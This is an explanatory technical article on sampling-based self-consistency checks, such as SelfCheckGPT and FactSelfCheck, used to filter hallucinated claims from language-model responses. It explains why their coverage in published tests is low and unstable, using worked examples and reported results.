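# Sampling-based self-consistency checks as filters for hallucinated claims: why coverage is low and unstable

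## What a claim filter does and how its results are measured

A sampling-based self-consistency check is a way to find false statements in text written by a large language model, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It asks the model the same question several times, compares the answers, and gives each statement a score that rises with the number of answers it appears in. A developer can turn the check into a filter by deleting the low-scoring statements before anyone reads the response. The check doesn't need a database of facts or access to the model's inner workings, so it works even with models that a company offers only through a website.

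Filters of this kind can keep nearly every statement and still leave errors in most responses. *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses* (Noh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested one on short machine-written biographies. The filter kept 97% of the statements, and 88% of the biographies still contained at least one false statement. Both figures can be true because the first is a share of individual statements and the second is a share of whole responses.

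### Hallucinations and atomic claims

Hallucinations are plausible falsehoods that language models produce. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, trace them to training and testing methods that reward guessing over admitting uncertainty. The guesses are often specific, such as a date or the title of a thesis, and usually appear among correct statements. Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, use the example of a sentence about Abraham Lincoln that correctly gives his office and what he was best known for, but says he was born in Idaho instead of Kentucky. Deleting the whole sentence would remove correct information along with the error.

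Filters work on atomic claims, which are short statements taken from a response that a checker can judge true or false on their own. *FActScore* (Min, Krishna and colleagues, 2023), a widely used measure of factual accuracy, uses this unit because one sentence can contain both true and false information. Splitting the sentence also means the checker doesn't have to label it "partly supported". *OpenFActScore* (2025), an open-source version of the measure, lists the assumptions behind this approach: nobody can reasonably dispute whether a source supports a claim, the reference material does not contradict itself, and every claim matters equally, so a wrong middle name counts as much as a wrong drug dose.

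A text can mislead even when every claim in it is true. *Merging Facts, Crafting Fallacies* (2024) describes a paragraph about the name Dick Hanley that mixes up different people. Wikipedia supports each of its claims, so the paragraph gets a perfect score on claim-by-claim checking. The measures below also miss this kind of error.

Someone also has to decide which claims are true, and the rules differ between studies. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled claims by hand using Google, and they accepted subjective statements along with factual ones. Other researchers leave the labelling to a language model that compares each claim with a reference text. These differences in labelling limit how well results can be compared across studies.

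### Sampling and temperature

A language model writes one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token, and the software draws one at random according to these probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. At temperature T, the software in effect raises each probability to the power 1/T and rescales the results so they sum to 1.

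Suppose two tokens are possible, with probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 at temperature 1. At temperature 0.5 the probabilities become about 0.84 and 0.16, and at temperature 2 about 0.60 and 0.40. At temperature 0 the software always picks the more likely token, so repeated runs should give the same text. A self-consistency check would then be useless, because every claim would recur in every answer and get the top score. The check needs sampled responses, which are further answers to the same prompt that can differ from the original by chance.

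Kalai and colleagues asked the model DeepSeek-V3 three times for Kalai's birthday, telling it to answer only if it knew. It answered 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the real date is in autumn. A reader who saw only one of these answers would have no reason to doubt it, but the differences among all three show that at least two are wrong and make the third suspect.

### The steps of a filter

The procedure that Mohri and Hashimoto set out has become the usual one for filtering claims:

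1. A language model splits the response into atomic claims.
2. A scoring method assigns a number to each claim. In a self-consistency check this is a consistency score from 0 to 1, which is higher when more of the sampled responses agree with the claim.
3. The filter removes every claim whose score lies below a chosen cut-off.
4. A language model joins the remaining claims into readable text.

The simplest consistency score is the frequency score, the fraction of sampled responses that contain or support the claim. Mohri and Hashimoto drew five samples at temperature 1.0 and had GPT-4 count the matches. A claim found in four of the five samples scores 0.8.

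A filter can only delete claims; it cannot correct a false one or supply a fact the model left out, as Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*. For the Lincoln sentence, the best possible outcome is a sentence with no birthplace. The joining step is also risky, because a model that rewrites the surviving claims could add or drop something. Mohri and Hashimoto assume in their proofs that it does neither, and suggest showing users the list of claims next to the finished text so they can compare the two.

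### Coverage and retention

Two numbers describe how well a filter did. Coverage is the share of responses whose remaining claims are all true after filtering. Retention is the average share of a response's claims that survive, whether they are true or false. For a test set of m responses:

Coverage = (number of responses with no surviving false claim) / m

Retention = (1/m) × the sum, over all responses, of (claims kept / claims before filtering)

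Coverage gives no partial credit. A response with one surviving false claim fails, and so does a response with ten.

A made-up example illustrates the two numbers. Four responses contain five claims each, and the filter scores every claim against five sampled responses, so all scores are multiples of 0.2. The cut-off is 0.5. Four of the twenty claims are false, so the false-claim share (the fraction of all claims that are false before filtering) is 20%.

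| Response | Scores of true claims | Scores of false claims | Claims kept | All remaining claims true? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0, 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | none | 5 of 5 | yes |
| B | 1.0, 0.8, 0.8, 0.6 | 0.2 | 4 of 5 | yes |
| C | 1.0, 1.0, 0.6, 0.4 | 0.8 | 4 of 5 | no |
| D | 0.4, 0.4, 0.2 | 0.4, 0.2 | 0 of 5 | yes (empty) |

Three of the four responses pass, so coverage is 3/4 = 0.75. Retention is (1.0 + 0.8 + 0.8 + 0) / 4 = 0.65. The filter works as intended on response B, removing the one false claim and keeping everything else. In response C, the false claim recurs in four of the five samples and scores higher than two of the true claims, so no cut-off can remove it without also removing those two.

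Response D passes because nothing remains of it. The three true claims in it went the same way as the two false ones. Moving the cut-off shows where this leads:

| Cut-off | Retention | Coverage | Responses with any claim left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.3 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 4 of 4 |
| 0.5 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 3 of 4 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 3 of 4 |
| above 1 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 0 of 4 |

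Coverage and retention mean little without each other, because a filter can achieve perfect coverage by deleting every claim. If it deletes nothing, retention is perfect but coverage stays at the model's unfiltered rate, here one response in four.

Retention counts surviving false claims along with true ones, so high retention is not in itself a good sign. An ideal filter would keep the sixteen true claims in the example and remove the four false ones, for a retention of 0.80. Any retention above 0.80 on these four responses means that the filter kept at least one false claim. To separate good deletions from bad ones, Chen and colleagues also report "power", the average proportion of true claims that a filter keeps.

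There is a technical reason to count an emptied response as a success. Some methods guarantee in advance that coverage will reach a chosen level, which requires a fallback that can never fail. Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, therefore assume that a system may always decline to answer and that declining counts as zero error. Mohri and Hashimoto require that a high enough cut-off remove every claim, and warn that the cut-off needed for a guarantee may leave outputs uninformative or empty. However, counting empty responses as successes makes results look better than they are for a user who wanted an answer. Chen and colleagues argue that an empty response is a failure whenever the system had the information to answer correctly.

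### Target coverage

The target coverage is the coverage that a user asks for. Researchers write it as 1 − α, where α is the share of responses with a surviving false claim that the user will tolerate. Noh and colleagues test three common settings:

| α | Target coverage | Tolerated failures per 1,000 responses |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 80% | 200 |
| 0.1 | 90% | 100 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 50 |

A 95% target means that 95% of responses should contain no false claims after filtering. A response left with nineteen true claims and one false claim counts as a failure, even though 95% of its claims are true.

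Researchers usually cite medicine and law to justify such a strict standard. Mohri and Hashimoto name both fields, along with robotics, as areas where outputs should be correct with a probability set by the user. Chen and colleagues add finance, and argue that in such settings one fabricated claim can destroy trust and have serious consequences. Noh and colleagues reproduce an answer comparing the drugs amitriptyline and alprazolam that contains nineteen true claims and two false ones. One of the false claims is that confusion is not a typical side effect. That claim could mislead a patient who feels confused after taking the medicine, however accurate the rest of the answer is.

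Strict targets can also leave little to read. Cherian and colleagues filtered a four-sentence answer about how often people need the shingles vaccine. They set the cut-off by conformal calibration, which chooses it from labelled past responses to meet a target. With the frequency score and a 90% target, the filter removed nearly the whole answer. With an improved score and a 63% target, it kept almost all of it. Noh and colleagues object that lowering the target to keep more text is unsuitable where the stakes are high. Measuring coverage cannot settle this disagreement, because it is partly about what users need.

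### The second meaning of "coverage"

Some papers use "coverage" to mean the share of responses that still contain at least one claim after filtering. Rehman and Yeh (2026) call this share "response coverage" in *Conformal Factuality Control for Multi-Hop Retrieval-Augmented Generation*. Chen and colleagues use a clearer name, the non-empty rate. A stricter cut-off tends to raise coverage as defined by the formula above and lower the non-empty rate, so a reader who confuses the two may mistake a filter's main drawback for its main benefit. Papers that reserve "coverage" for the non-empty rate call the share of responses without a false claim "empirical factuality" or "full support".

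In a companion paper, Rehman and Yeh (2026), in *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers*, give an identity that links the two:

P(all true) = 1 − P(non-empty) + P(non-empty) × P(all true given non-empty)

Here P(all true) is coverage as defined above. A response passes if it is empty, which has probability 1 − P(non-empty), or if it contains only true claims, which has the probability given by the product at the end of the identity. In the made-up example with a cut-off of 0.5, three of four responses are non-empty and two of those three are free of false claims, so the identity gives 1 − 0.75 + 0.75 × 2/3 = 0.75. A user who looks only at non-empty responses finds an error in one out of three, a higher rate than the one out of four implied by the coverage figure.

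The gap can be much wider in practice. In their multi-hop study, Rehman and Yeh filtered GPT-4o-mini's answers to questions from Natural Questions, a collection of real search queries. They scored claims by their similarity to retrieved documents instead of by self-consistency, but the arithmetic is the same for any score. At a 95% target, 96.43% of the responses contained no claim that the evidence failed to support, but only 9.70% contained any claim at all. Of those, 71.72% had no unsupported claim, so more than a quarter still had at least one. Putting 9.70% and 71.72% into the identity gives about 97.3%, which differs slightly from 96.43% because each published figure is an average over 100 random splits of the data.

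## How sampling-based checks score a claim

Self-consistency checks base their scores on the assumption that facts a model has learned well recur across sampled responses, while invented details differ from one sample to the next. Manakul, Liusie and Gales (2023) explain this assumption in *SelfCheckGPT* using next-word probabilities. After "Lionel Messi is a", a model whose training text often mentioned Messi gives "footballer" a high probability and "carpenter" a very low one, so almost every sample contains the right profession. After "John Smith is a", the probability is spread over many professions, so repeated samples contain different ones.

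The assumption can fail in both directions. A model may produce the same error in every sample, and a true detail may appear in only one sample because a short biography cannot include everything.

### SelfCheckGPT

SelfCheckGPT set the pattern for later checks. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers a prompt at temperature 0. This answer is the response to check.
2. The same model answers the same prompt N more times at temperature 1. Manakul and colleagues used N = 20.
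3. The software splits the response into sentences.
4. A comparison method compares each sentence with each of the N samples. The average over the samples is the sentence's score.

Manakul and colleagues publish inconsistency scores, in which 1 marks a likely hallucination. Subtracting each score from 1 gives a consistency score. Of the five comparison methods they tried, the Prompt and NLI variants were the most accurate.

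The Prompt variant shows a language model one sample and one sentence and asks, "Is the sentence supported by the context above?" The answers become numbers:

Consistency = (1/N) × the sum of aₙ over the N samples, where aₙ is 1 for "Yes", 0 for "No" and 0.5 for any other output

A sentence with 13 "Yes" and 7 "No" answers scores 0.65. GPT-3 answered "Yes" or "No" 98% of the time, so the value for any other answer, 0.5, was rarely used.

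The score depends on the judging model as well as on the samples. Manakul and colleagues had both GPT-3 and ChatGPT judge the same 7,632 pairs of a sentence and a sample, and the two models gave opposite answers for 1,405 of them, or 18%. The method is also expensive because it needs a separate question for every pair. Checking the whole test set against 20 samples cost about $200 with GPT-3 and $20 with ChatGPT.

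The NLI variant replaces the question with a smaller, cheaper model. NLI stands for natural language inference, the task of deciding whether one text entails another, contradicts it, or does neither (the "neutral" class). For each sample the NLI model computes a raw number for every class. SelfCheckGPT uses only the numbers for entailment, zₑ, and contradiction, z꜀:

Consistency = (1/N) × the sum over the N samples of exp(zₑ) / (exp(zₑ) + exp(z꜀))

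The remaining three variants compare texts more crudely. The BERTScore variant finds the sentence in each sample closest in meaning to the one being tested, then averages the similarities. The question-answering variant turns the sentence into multiple-choice questions and counts how often the samples lead to the same answers as the response. The n-gram variant counts words or short word sequences in the samples and the response, and its best version scores a sentence by its rarest word.

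### FactSelfCheck

A sentence-level score can't separate a true detail from a false one in the same sentence. Sawczyn, Binkowski and colleagues (2025), in *FactSelfCheck*, therefore score individual facts. They write each fact as a triple of two things and the relation between them, such as (Robert Smith, member of, The Cure). A set of triples is called a knowledge graph. A language model builds the graphs in stages:

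1. It lists the entities in the response, such as people, places and dates.
2. It lists the types of relation that connect them.
3. It goes through the response sentence by sentence and extracts triples, using the two lists.
4. It extracts triples from each sample, using the entities and relations already found in the response.

The shared lists keep the wording uniform. Without them, the same fact might appear as "born in" in one graph and "place of birth" in another, and the software would have to detect that the two match.

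Sawczyn and colleagues then offer three ways to score a triple. The graph-frequency score applies the frequency score to graphs, counting a sample only if its graph contains exactly that triple.

The LLM-judged graph score allows looser matches. A language model is given the triple and one sample's graph and answers whether the graph supports the triple. The score is the share of "yes" answers. The text variant uses the sample's full text instead, so it needs no sample graphs. Both scores exclude any answer that is not a clear "yes" or "no".

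Checking individual facts instead of whole sentences can take more computation. Each passage in the SelfCheckGPT test set has about 8 sentences and 23 extracted facts. With 20 samples, Sawczyn and colleagues' formulas give about 30 model calls per passage for graph frequency, 470 for the text variant and 490 for the judged graph, compared with 160 for SelfCheckGPT's Prompt variant. These counts exclude the calls that produce the samples.

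A passage about the Bosnian footballer Kenan Hasagić shows the benefit of scoring facts individually. GPT-3 described him as a midfielder born on 28 April 1988, but Wikipedia lists him as a goalkeeper born on 1 February 1980. SelfCheckGPT gave the opening sentence a consistency score of 0, so a filter would delete the whole sentence, including his correct nationality. FactSelfCheck gave the nationality 1.00, "professional footballer" 0.80 and the wrong birth date 0.00.

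In the same passage, the false claim that he was a midfielder scored 0.45, while the true claim that he played for the club Željezničar, which Wikipedia confirms, scored 0.40. Any cut-off low enough to keep the true claim also keeps the false one.

### Samples that do not mention the claim

A sampled response can agree with a claim, contradict it, or not address it. Suppose a biography of an invented scientist, Maria Keller, claims that she was born in Graz. Of five sampled responses, two also give Graz, one gives Linz, and two give no birthplace.

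The frequency score is 2/5 = 0.40, because only two samples contain the claim. The Prompt variant gives the same result. A text with no birthplace does not support the claim that she was born in Graz, so the correct answer to the variant's question is "No" for the two samples that omit the birthplace and for the one that gives Linz. FactSelfCheck's three scores are also 0.40 if extraction and judging work as intended. All of these methods count a missing birthplace against the claim.

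In the NLI variant, by contrast, a good NLI model puts nearly all its probability on the neutral class when a sample doesn't address the claim, and SelfCheckGPT's formula drops that class. The score then depends on how the small remainder divides between entailment and contradiction. If the probabilities are 0.04 for entailment, 0.95 for neutral and 0.01 for contradiction, the sample contributes 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.01) = 0.80. Swapping the entailment and contradiction probabilities changes its contribution to 0.20.

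If the two agreeing samples count as 1 and the contradicting one as 0, the Graz claim scores 0.72 when each silent sample counts as 0.80, and 0.48 when each counts as 0.20. A cut-off of 0.5 keeps the claim in the first case and rejects it in the second, although the samples contain the same information about her birthplace in both.

A check could also count silence in the claim's favour, by scoring the probability that a sample does not contradict it. *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues, 2026) compares all three treatments, under the names entailment, contrasted entailment (which leaves out the neutral class) and non-contradiction. The table below applies them to the Graz claim and three other made-up cases. It assumes that the NLI model assigns a probability of 1 to agreement or contradiction when either is present,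 and that a silent sample contributes 0.5 to contrasted entailment.

| Five samples | Entailment | Contrasted entailment | Non-contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 agree, 1 contradicts, 2 silent | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.80 |
| 1 agrees, 4 silent | 0.20 | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| 5 silent | 0.00 | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| 5 contradict | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

Non-contradiction keeps false claims that no other sample mentions. If one response includes an invented prize for Keller and no other sample mentions it, nothing contradicts the claim, so it gets the top score. Entailment removes that claim, but it also removes true details that the model rarely includes. A real but minor award that appears in one sample out of five scores 0.20, below a cut-off of 0.5. Contrasted entailment puts both the invented prize and the real award near the middle of the scale, where small changes in the NLI model's output determine which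 side of the cut-off they fall on.

In tests, scoring worked best when samples that didn't mention a claim counted against it. Bouchard and colleagues had five models write biographies and answer questions about science and geography, which made ten combinations of model and question set. They drew ten samples per question and used a language model to label the claims by comparing them with Wikipedia.

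The main measure was the AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen true claim scores higher than a randomly chosen false one. A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Entailment had the highest AUROC of the three treatments in all ten combinations. For GPT-4o's biographies, the AUROC was 0.72 for entailment, 0.68 for contrasted entailment and 0.63 for non-contradiction. A claim's absence from other samples is therefore some evidence that it is false, although an AUROC of 0.72 means more than a quarter of true–false pairs are ranked in the wrong order.

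Bouchard and colleagues also tested a method meant to make every sample address the claim. A language model turns each claim into a question, the original model answers that question several times, and the score measures how well the answers agree. The results were worse. For biographies, the best version for each model had an AUROC between 0.62 and 0.65, compared with 0.72 to 0.79 for entailment. Many claims don't convert into a question with a single right answer, so correct answers can differ and look inconsistent. For example, the claim that Katherine Ryan was an actor becomes "What was Katherine Ryan's profession?", but she is also a comedian, writer, presenter and singer.

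A check can give a claim a separate label when another sample doesn't address it. *Fine-Grained Self-Endorsement Improves Factuality and Reasoning* (Wang, Song and colleagues, 2024) has a model assume that another sample's facts are true, then judge whether a claim is "true, false, or inconclusive." In the paper's example about the Russian Blue cat, the model judged the claim that the breed is popular for its intelligence to be inconclusive because the other sample did not mention intelligence.

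The same example shows how inconsistent these judgments can be. The model marked a detailed claim about the range of coat shades as true, although the facts used for comparison described only a blue-gray coat whose exact colour can vary. It marked a claim about a silver-gray coat as false because the other sample had "blue-gray", though many readers would take both terms to describe the same colour.

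### The original SelfCheckGPT test

In 2023 there was no standard dataset for this task, so Manakul and colleagues made one. They picked 238 subjects, mostly people, from among the longest articles in a Wikipedia collection and had GPT-3 write a passage about each. Human annotators labelled 39.9% of the 1,908 sentences seriously inaccurate, 33.1% partly inaccurate and 27.0% accurate. For the main test, Manakul and colleagues merged the two inaccurate groups, so 73% of the sentences counted as non-factual. Current models make far fewer errors on such well-documented subjects, so the results are mainly of historical interest.

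Manakul and colleagues measured success by the area under the precision–recall curve, or AUC-PR. Suppose a check flags every sentence that scores below some cut-off. Precision is the share of flagged sentences that are false, and recall is the share of false sentences that the check flags. A lower cut-off usually gives higher precision and lower recall. AUC-PR summarises precision over all cut-offs, so it measures how well the scores rank the sentences.

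A common way to compute the area under the precision-recall curve is to rank the sentences from lowest to highest consistency score and average the precision at each false sentence. If four sentences rank in the order false, false, true, false, the precision at the three false ones is 1/1, 2/2 and 3/4, which average about 0.92. A random order would give roughly the share of false sentences, which is 0.75 here.

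The chance level in the SelfCheckGPT test was therefore 72.96 on a scale of 100. Sawczyn and colleagues warn that even a check that gives every sentence the same score can get a high AUC-PR, and this happens when most sentences are false. The table shows the scores for finding false sentences and for finding true ones:

| Comparison method | AUC-PR, false sentences | AUC-PR, true sentences |
|---|---|---|
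| Chance | 72.96 | 27.04 |
| BERTScore | 81.96 | 44.23 |
| Question answering | 84.26 | 48.14 |
| n-gram (rarest word) | 85.63 | 58.47 |
| NLI | 92.50 | 66.08 |
| Prompt | 93.42 | 67.09 |

The Prompt variant scored 93.42 for false sentences, compared with 87.51 for the best method that used GPT-3's own word probabilities. When Manakul and colleagues replaced the 20 samples with the opening paragraph of the real Wikipedia article, the Prompt variant's score rose only to 93.59.

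The right-hand column matters more for a filter, because a filter is meant to keep true sentences. There the Prompt variant reached 67.09, and the Wikipedia paragraph raised it to 73.11. Part of the high score for false sentences came from passages that GPT-3 had invented entirely. Manakul and colleagues ran a harder test that left those passages out and looked only for seriously inaccurate sentences. The Prompt variant scored 53.19, against a chance level of 29.72.

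### Ranking claims and clearing whole responses

A check can rank sentences well and still be unable to remove every false sentence from a response without also deleting true ones. For example, if a check ranks a response's four sentences from least to most consistent with the samples, and the order is false, false, true, false, its AUC-PR for detecting false sentences is 0.92, close to SelfCheckGPT's headline figure. But the last false sentence scores as more consistent than the only true one, so a filter has to delete all four to remove every error.

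Coverage depends on these high-scoring errors, however well the check ranks the other claims. AUC-PR and AUROC pool the claims from all responses, so they don't show whether these errors are concentrated in a few responses or spread over many.

FactSelfCheck's results make the difference concrete. Sawczyn and colleagues had GPT-4o label 5,488 facts from the SelfCheckGPT passages by comparing them with the subjects' Wikipedia biographies. The text variant ranked these facts with an AUC-PR of 93.41. At a consistency cut-off of 0.7, which had worked best on the same data, it produced these results:

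| | Kept | Removed |
|---|---|---|
| True facts | 951 | 832 |
| False facts | 175 | 3,530 |

The check caught 95% of the false facts, but it also removed 47% of the true ones. Of the facts that remained, about one in six was false. (GPT-4o counted a fact as false if the biography did not support it, so some of these may be true details that the biography leaves out.)

Coverage depends on how the 175 surviving false facts are distributed across the 238 passages, which the table does not show. If each is in a different passage, 175 passages fail and coverage is 26%. If they cluster in a few dozen passages, coverage is above 80%. The ranking score and all four counts in the table would be the same in both cases.

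A consistency score can't be read as the probability that a claim is true. In Bouchard and colleagues' biography tests, the average gap between a claim's entailment score and the share of true claims among those with similar scores was between 0.10 and 0.15. For non-contradiction scores, the gap ranged from 0.16 to 0.61, depending on the model. A developer who sets the cut-off at 0.9 can't assume that nine out of ten claims at that score are true, let alone that nine out of ten responses will be free of errors.

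### Where the scores help

The checks raise the share of true claims. Bouchard and colleagues ranked the claims in Gemini 2.5 Flash's biographies by consistency and removed the least consistent half. Of all the claims, 0.72 were true; of those left, about 0.90 were.

The scores can also guide corrections. Sawczyn and colleagues gave GPT-4o the flawed GPT-3 passages and asked it to correct them from its own knowledge, without any reference text. In the baseline condition GPT-4o received only the original prompt and the passage. In the other two conditions it also received a list of suspected errors, either whole sentences flagged by SelfCheckGPT or single facts flagged by FactSelfCheck. GPT-4o then judged the corrected sentences against the Wikipedia biographies:

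| Information given to GPT-4o | Factual | Non-factual | Declined to correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| No list of errors | 0.23 | 0.74 | 0.04 |
| Flagged sentences | 0.25 | 0.70 | 0.05 |
| Flagged facts | 0.31 | 0.64 | 0.05 |

Flagging single facts raised the share of factual sentences by about a third, while flagging whole sentences made little difference. A list of facts gives the correcting model the specific part of a sentence to change. The results probably make both methods look somewhat better than they are, because Sawczyn and colleagues chose the flagging cut-offs using the same passages. Even when single facts were flagged, nearly two thirds of the corrected sentences were still non-factual.

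Wang and colleagues got larger gains by writing a new response instead of repairing the old one. They drew ten samples, scored the facts in all of them against each other, and had the model write a new answer from the highest-scoring facts. This method can add a fact that the first response lacked, which a filter cannot do. For biographies by LLaMA2-7B-Chat, a small open model, the share of facts that Wikipedia supported rose from 53.2% to 67.7%, while the average number of facts per biography fell only from 16.8 to 14.9. The new biographies still contained an average of almost five facts each that Wikipedia did not support.

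## What coverage and retention these checks reached in tests

Noh and colleagues measured the coverage and retention of three sampling-based checks, which they used as baselines for their own filter. The best of the three reached 64% coverage on medical answers and 37% on biographies.

### The two test sets

Both test sets come from Cherian and colleagues. GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses, and GPT-4o then split them into atomic claims.

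The first set, MedLFQA, contains health questions, each with a reference answer. GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled a claim true if the reference answer supported it. Physicians wrote 201 of the reference answers, but language models wrote many of the others.

The second set, which Noh and colleagues call WikiBio, contains short biographies of people with Wikipedia articles. For each claim, a keyword search found relevant Wikipedia passages, and GPT-3.5-Turbo judged whether they supported the claim.

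Noh and colleagues drew 2,000 responses at random from each set:

| | MedLFQA | WikiBio |
|---|---|---|
| Responses | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Claims | 33,833 | 53,804 |
| Average claims per response | 16.9 | 26.9 |
| Responses used for testing | 500 | 500 |
| Basis for the labels | Reference answers | Wikipedia passages |

The other 1,500 responses in each set were reserved for filters that need labelled examples to choose a cut-off. The sampling-based checks don't choose a cut-off this way, so their results come only from the 500 test responses.

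### Overall results

The check that Noh and colleagues call SelfCheck follows SelfCheckGPT. The other two are the text (FSC-text) and knowledge-graph (FSC-KG) versions of FactSelfCheck.

| Check | MedLFQA coverage | MedLFQA retention | WikiBio coverage | WikiBio retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SelfCheck | 0.56 | 0.97 | 0.12 | 0.97 |
| FSC-text | 0.63 | 0.85 | 0.33 | 0.77 |
| FSC-KG | 0.64 | 0.88 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

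SelfCheck removed only 3% of the claims on average, and 44% of the medical answers still contained a false claim. FSC-KG removed ten times as large a share of the claims in the biographies, but nearly two thirds of the biographies still contained a false claim.

The two FactSelfCheck versions had higher coverage, but this doesn't prove that they are better at telling true claims from false ones, because they also deleted much more text, which tends to raise coverage by itself. A fair ranking would compare all three checks at the same retention. The comparison in the table that comes closest to this is between the two FactSelfCheck versions on MedLFQA, where FSC-KG leads by only 0.01 in coverage and 0.03 in retention.

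The graph version, FSC-KG, is also slow. With Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, it took an average of 19.30 seconds to score one biography, compared with 3.25 seconds for SelfCheck. For the 500 test biographies, that comes to about 2 hours 41 minutes for FSC-KG and 27 minutes for SelfCheck.

Noh and colleagues conclude that sampling-based checks are unsuitable when every remaining claim must be true. They object to the unpredictable coverage as much as to the low coverage, since users can't specify a level in advance. Their own filter, calibrated to a 90% target, reached 0.90 coverage on both datasets, with retention of 0.50 on MedLFQA and 0.25 on WikiBio.

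### Differences between groups

Noh and colleagues also divided each test set into groups in two ways. For one division, which they used on both sets, they estimated the risk of false claims from the wording alone. Long responses, lists, numbers and absolute words such as "always" or "cure" raise the risk score, while phrases that cite evidence, such as "according to", lower it.

The other division is by the purpose of the question for MedLFQA and by the number of views of the subject's Wikipedia page for WikiBio. In MedLFQA, keywords in the prompt determine the purpose. "What is" marks a request for information, "what does it mean" a request to interpret a symptom, and "can I take" a request for advice on what to do.

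The table gives the coverage in each group:

| Group | SelfCheck | FSC-text | FSC-KG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedLFQA: information | 0.49 | 0.59 | 0.58 |
| MedLFQA: interpretation | 0.54 | 0.59 | 0.63 |
| MedLFQA: action | 0.64 | 0.74 | 0.73 |
| MedLFQA: low risk | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| MedLFQA: medium risk | 0.56 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| MedLFQA: high risk | 0.41 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| WikiBio: few page views | 0.11 | 0.42 | 0.46 |
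| WikiBio: medium page views | 0.13 | 0.31 | 0.27 |
| WikiBio: many page views | 0.11 | 0.26 | 0.39 |
| WikiBio: low risk | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.43 |
| WikiBio: medium risk | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.32 |
| WikiBio: high risk | 0.08 | 0.30 | 0.35 |

No check reached even an 80% coverage target in any group. The highest coverage was 0.74, for FSC-text on medical questions that ask for advice.

SelfCheck's coverage on MedLFQA falls from 0.64 for low-risk answers to 0.41 for high-risk ones, while its retention only falls from 0.98 to 0.97. A user who saw only how much text the filter removed could not tell that errors were more common in the high-risk answers.

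FSC-text had its best coverage, 0.42, for the people with the fewest page views and its worst, 0.26, for those with the most, contrary to the natural expectation that a model makes fewer mistakes about famous people. It also removed more from the biographies of the least-viewed people, with a retention of 0.69 compared with 0.82 for the most-viewed, which may explain part of the gap in coverage. FSC-KG did worst in the middle group, and SelfCheck's coverage was almost the same in all three groups.

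Noh and colleagues describe the coverage of these checks as "very low or unstable". In their results, coverage varies between datasets and between groups of responses. They report only one figure for each check and group, so the comparison does not measure how much that figure would change if someone drew new samples for the same responses.

Some of the smaller differences could be due to chance. Noh and colleagues don't give the group sizes, but if each group contains about a third of the 500 test responses, its coverage has a 95% margin of error of up to about 0.08. The difference between SelfCheck's coverage of 0.49 for information questions and 0.54 for interpretation questions would fall within that margin. The gap between 0.64 for low-risk answers and 0.41 for high-risk answers is too wide to be due to chance.

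### The missing baseline

The comparison doesn't include the coverage of the responses before filtering, so it doesn't directly show how much each check helped. Deleting claims cannot introduce an error into a response that had none, so filtering cannot lower coverage. The unfiltered coverage was therefore at most 0.56 for MedLFQA and 0.12 for WikiBio, the lowest values that any check reached on the same responses.

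Both versions of FactSelfCheck therefore raised coverage compared with no filter. FSC-text raised it by at least 0.07 on MedLFQA and 0.21 on WikiBio, and FSC-KG by at least 0.08 and 0.25. No such minimum can be given for SelfCheck, because the 12% of biographies that were error-free after its filtering may all have been error-free before it.

### The unknown settings

Noh and colleagues compare the checks at only one cut-off each and don't state which. They mention 0.5 only as an example cut-off. They also don't report the number of samples or the SelfCheckGPT variant. The instructions in the study's code repository, MLAI-Yonsei's *MACI*, don't give these details either, and users have to put the data files in place themselves. Anyone repeating the test would have to guess at settings that can change both coverage and retention considerably.

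SelfCheck seems to have been a frequency score in Noh and colleagues' paper. When comparing running times, they note that SelfCheck uses the same sampling process as the method of Cherian and colleagues, which relied on a frequency score. They also rank responses by their average SelfCheck score, which is labeled "mean frequency score" in the accompanying chart.

A retention of 0.97 would be surprising for an ordinary frequency score with a cut-off of 0.5. Two short biographies of the same person rarely contain the same two dozen details, so penalising omissions should have removed many more claims, including true ones. Either the cut-off was much lower, or the score did not penalise omissions in this way.

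The version that Cherian and colleagues used shows how the second explanation could work. Each sample contributes 1 if it supports the claim, 0 if it doesn't mention it and −1 if it contradicts it, and the score is the average. When the score is rescaled to run from 0 to 1, a claim that no sample mentions scores exactly 0.5. A filter that removes only claims below 0.5 would keep that claim and any other that at least as many samples support as contradict. It is unknown whether Noh and colleagues used this version, but it would be consistent with a filter that deletes almost nothing.

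The SelfCheck result therefore describes one lenient setting. A stricter cut-off on the same scores could have raised coverage and lowered retention. The comparison with Noh and colleagues' own filter is also less even than it looks, because they calibrated that filter on labelled responses to reach a chosen coverage but did not calibrate the sampling-based checks this way.

### Samples from a different model

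In this comparison, GPT-3.5-Turbo wrote the responses and Llama-3.3-70B produced the samples, so the test measured agreement between two models rather than one model's self-consistency.

Using Llama's samples instead of GPT-3.5-Turbo's own could affect the results in either direction. If GPT-3.5-Turbo habitually gets a date wrong, its own samples will repeat the error and support it, while Llama's may give the correct date and expose it. But Llama's samples may also lack a true detail that GPT-3.5-Turbo would have repeated, and the detail then loses support it would have had in a real self-check. Without a second run with GPT-3.5-Turbo's own samples, nobody can tell which effect was larger.

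### Labels from a language model

GPT-3.5-Turbo also labeled the claims as true or false. As in the FactSelfCheck test, a true claim could be labeled false because it was missing from the reference text. Such errors lower the measured coverage of every filter, while labeling false claims as true raises it.

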